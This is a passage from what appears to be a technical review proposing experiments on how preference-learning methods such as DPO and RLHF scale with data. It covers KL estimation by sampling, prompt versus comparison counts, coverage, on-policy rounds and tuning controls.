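*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) bounds reverse KL from the expert by the mean squared error in a policy's comparison scores, multiplied by a coverage constant and divided by 2β². In this design, the researchers know the true scores, so they can measure both the score error and the KL. If the score error fell as 1/n but the KL did not, the policy's errors would probably be on responses that the comparisons rarely include.

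The simulation in *Beyond RLHF* is a small version of this experiment, with ten possible responses per prompt. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) also describes a synthetic test with a known target. It measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that can't exceed log 2, between the trained policy and the distribution that theory predicts. That test checks the policy at the end of training, and testing the rate would require repeating it at many values of n.

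### Estimating KL divergence by sampling

A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to add up the KL divergence exactly. But it can report the probability of any particular response, so researchers can draw m responses from P and average the log-ratios:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{P(y_i \mid x_i)}{Q(y_i \mid x_i)}, \qquad y_i \sim P$$

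Forward KL requires samples from the expert, and reverse KL requires samples from the trained policy.

The relative error of this estimate grows as the policies get closer. If the log-ratios are roughly normal and the true divergence K is small, the standard error with m responses is about √(2K/m). With 10,000 responses and K = 0.001, it is 0.00045, nearly half of K. Adding Q/P − 1 to each term, as in the proof of the 1/n bound, leaves the expected value unchanged but cancels most of the noise, reducing the standard error to about 1.4% of K.

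*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes another way to reduce noise. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled text. Adding these values along the text gives an unbiased estimate with lower variance.

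Both methods can miss rare failures. Suppose 0.1% of the trained policy's responses are gibberish, and the expert assigns each one a log-probability 2,000 lower than the policy does, which is possible for a long text. These responses add 2 to reverse KL. A sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate could then be close to zero. Decoding settings can cause a different error. If a policy samples only from its five most likely tokens at each step, many responses have a probability of exactly zero, and forward KL from an expert that could produce any of them is infinite.

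The problem is worse if the expert is a person whose answers are available but whose probabilities are unknown. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) shows that, without further assumptions about the distributions, researchers who know P completely but have only N samples from Q can't guarantee that KL(P‖Q) is larger than about ln N, which is 9.2 for 10,000 samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a similar limit when both distributions are known only through samples. On a summarisation task, the policies in *Beyond RLHF* ended with a KL divergence of 24 to 64 from the reference policy. Certifying a divergence of 24 from samples alone would take about 26 billion samples.

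Forward KL is easier in one respect, because researchers could estimate b and α from held-out answers. It equals the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to the person's answers, minus the entropy of those answers. The entropy is unknown but doesn't depend on the policy, so researchers couldn't separate it from the floor but could still estimate the other two parameters.

### More prompts or more comparisons per prompt

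Theories that describe a dataset only by n implicitly predict that 10,000 comparisons are equally useful on 10,000 prompts or on 100. To test this, researchers could hold n constant and vary the number of prompts, P, using the known expert from the first design. Each pair should contain two new responses, so that reusing responses doesn't reduce the number of independent reward gaps. A simple model of the result is

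$$\text{error} = \frac{a}{P} + \frac{b}{n}$$

The first term is the error from learning on a limited set of prompts, and the second is the error from label noise. With a = 10, b = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the total error would be 0.101 on 10,000 prompts, 0.11 on 1,000 and 0.20 on 100. If the error depended only on n, it would be the same in all three cases.

An experiment that grows the dataset only by adding prompts can't separate the two terms. Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt at every dataset size, so the number of prompts, P, was always n/300. Under this model, both terms would fall in proportion to 1/n.

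In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of the grid. They trained on rankings of two, three or four responses per prompt while holding the total number of responses constant. With a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and 48,000 responses, the average reward score rose from 53.8 with two responses per prompt to 55.3 with four. They concluded that extra responses help more than extra prompts.

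But the number of comparisons can change even when the total number of responses is fixed. Two responses to each of 24,000 prompts form 24,000 pairs, while four responses to each of 12,000 prompts form 72,000. The results also include settings with equal numbers of pairs, because three responses to each of 24,000 prompts form 72,000. The table shows these settings for a method that learns from the whole ranking.

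| Model | Pairs | Three responses per prompt | Four responses, half as many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 9,000 | 53.3 | 52.3 |
| OPT-1.3B | 72,000 | 55.5 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 9,000 | 56.1 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 72,000 | 56.3 | 57.5 |

With the number of pairs held equal, using more prompts gave better results in three of the four settings. The differences are small, and the LLaMA results come from a single seed, so this is weak evidence either way. The extra responses also came from two other models, which changed the sampling policy. Supervised training on only the highest-ranked response improved results by a similar amount (from 52.6 to 55.1 for the OPT model with 48,000 responses), so part of the original gain probably came from having better responses to imitate.

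Another version could compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such comparisons produced better reward models than pairs from the same prompt, mainly when the responses to each prompt were very similar. Standard DPO can't use cross-prompt comparisons, because the term β log Z(x) cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

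### Coverage and on-policy rounds with equal labels

If the expert is known, researchers can also control coverage by drawing each response from the expert with probability s and from the reference policy otherwise. The expert's probability for any response is then at most 1/s times the sampling policy's, so setting s to 1, 0.1 and 0.01 limits the density ratio to 1, 10 and 100.

The theory predicts that worse coverage raises b but leaves the exponent α unchanged, so the three curves should be parallel on logarithmic axes once n is large. If worse coverage still lowered α at large n, that would contradict this prediction. If b hardly changed, the density ratio would be a poor measure of coverage for language models, perhaps because they learn from features that many responses share.

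The second half of the design compares one offline batch of 100,000 labels with five on-policy rounds of 20,000. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses a form of on-policy DPO in which each round fits only its newest batch. If initial coverage is good, the five rounds should therefore end with about five times the KL divergence of the single batch. If it is poor, the on-policy rounds should do better, provided each batch is above the threshold size. If the experiment finds no such reversal at any level of coverage, that would be strong evidence against the theory's explanation of why on-policy data helps. A version that keeps the labels from earlier rounds would separate the harm of discarding them from the benefit of newer responses.

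Earlier comparisons generally haven't held the number of labels equal. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that further rounds of DPO with online data achieved higher gold reward than offline DPO at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. The offline run had more offline data than the first iteration, so the result isn't simply due to a very small offline dataset, but the two methods still weren't compared using the same number of labels.

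Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) come closest to the proposed design in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts with one simulated label each, and compared offline RLHF with versions that update the sampling policy periodically or after every 64 labels. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000.

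On-policy sampling accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. The best method also estimates its uncertainty about each pair and selects the most uncertain pairs for labeling. Even the ordinary online method updated the policy twice as often as the offline method and generated about 32 responses per label, compared with about four. These choices are sensible when labels are the main expense, but they make it hard to tell which change helped.

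Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million labels with their method would match 1 billion with offline RLHF. The projection comes from fitting each method's win rate with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

This curve has no floor on the error, so it assumes that every method would eventually win all its comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that would require unlimited reward gaps. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset tested. If offline RLHF levelled off below the new method's win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up. The saving could also be much smaller than a thousandfold if the new method levelled off first. Refitting the data with an adjustable error floor would show how much the projection depends on this assumption.

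The experiment doesn't measure distance from an expert either. Its KL penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent parameters, not to a fixed reference policy, so the policy has no fixed regularised optimum to approach.

### Trained policies and human labels

The fourth design tests whether reward levels off or keeps growing slowly as researchers add more human comparisons. Aouad and colleagues found slow growth, but they used labels from a model and did not train policies. Researchers could train policies on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million human comparisons, then ask other people to compare each policy's responses with the reference policy's.

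The tenfold increase from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would be the most informative. The table shows what share of the total rise between 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons should come from this step.

| Shape of the curve | Further rise by 1 million |
|---|---|
| log n | 50% |
| √(log n) | 42% |
| Ceiling, with a shortfall proportional to n^(−0.1) | 35% |
| Ceiling, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n | 8% |
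| Ceiling, with a shortfall proportional to 1/n | 1% |

If the win rate roughly tracks reward and rises by ten points between 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons, the √(log n) curve predicts a further 4.2 points by 1 million, while a ceiling with a 1/√n shortfall predicts 0.8. About 5,000 human judgements of each policy would give the increase a standard error of one point, enough to make one of these predictions unlikely. A very slow approach to a ceiling predicts 3.5 points, and distinguishing that from 4.2 would take about 80,000 judgements of each policy. The experiment could therefore rule out a ceiling close to the win rate at 100,000 comparisons, but not one far above it.

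The policies must also be allowed to move further from the reference policy as n grows, because with a fixed KL budget, reward would level off under either theory. If rewards are normal and the budget follows the log(pn) rule from Aouad and colleagues, with p = 0.01 as before, β should halve as n rises from 1,000 to 1 million comparisons.

Collecting a million human labels for this experiment would be expensive. The StackExchange votes used in *WorldPM* are cheaper, but if the voters differ from the people who judge the policies, that could also make the gain level off.

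### Controls

Changing β at a fixed learning rate can have the opposite of the intended effect. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that β affects both the preference model and the size of each update. The gradient with respect to the log-ratio margin Δ between the two responses has magnitude βσ(−βΔ), so a small β also means slow training. If updates become negligible once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ, training stops at

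$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

When β is below 2τ, the policy hardly moves. The margin is largest at about β = 4.6τ and shrinks as β increases beyond that. Kruzhilov found this pattern with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and plain gradient descent. Averaged over five seeds, the KL divergence from the reference policy was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but 0.54 at β = 0.01. Results across a wider range of β suggested that τ is about 0.0006, so the policy would barely train at β = 0.001. AdamW, a common optimiser that adjusts its step sizes automatically, hides part of the effect, except when β is very small.

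These runs used one dataset size, but the result matters for any experiment that varies n. An experimenter who lowers β as the dataset grows could mistake a stall caused by slower training for a ceiling. Retuning the learning rate along with β at each n would avoid this, as would Kruzhilov's rescaled loss, which has the same optimum as DPO but doesn't shrink the updates as β falls. Standard DPO losses are not comparable between values of β, so researchers should choose settings by KL or by a validation loss computed at one common β.

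In the known-expert design, β also determines the target, so the main curve should keep β at β₀ and retune only the learning rate. A second curve could use the best β at each n, and that β should approach β₀ as label noise averages out.

Training length creates a similar problem, because the number of passes and the number of updates can't both stay constant as the dataset grows. With 100 comparisons per update, one pass over 1,000 comparisons takes ten updates, and one pass over a million takes 10,000. Giving the small dataset 10,000 updates would repeat it 1,000 times. The main runs should use a fixed number of passes, and a second set should use the training length with the lowest validation loss at each n. If the two sets of runs have different exponents, part of the apparent effect of data comes from training length. Aouad and colleagues chose their learning rate in trials with 75,000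 comparisons and used it at every size from 600 to 300,000, so some of their smallest runs might have improved with separate tuning.

Tuning also inflates scores. If the scores of ten equally good settings each have a standard error of one point, the highest-scoring setting will appear about 1.5 points better than it is. Every dataset size should get the same number of tuning runs, and the final scores should come from prompts not used in tuning.

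Each repeated run should use a new sample of comparisons as well as a new random seed. The theory describes the estimation error that depends on which comparisons are sampled, and training several times on the same 1,000 comparisons measures only the variation due to the optimiser.

Experiments that measure reward need a different judge from the one that labelled the training data. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulator to label responses and to calculate win rates, so their results don't show whether the improvement would hold under a different judge. Song and colleagues used separate reward models for labelling and testing, and checked the results with GPT-4. If people label the training data, different people should judge the trained policy's responses.
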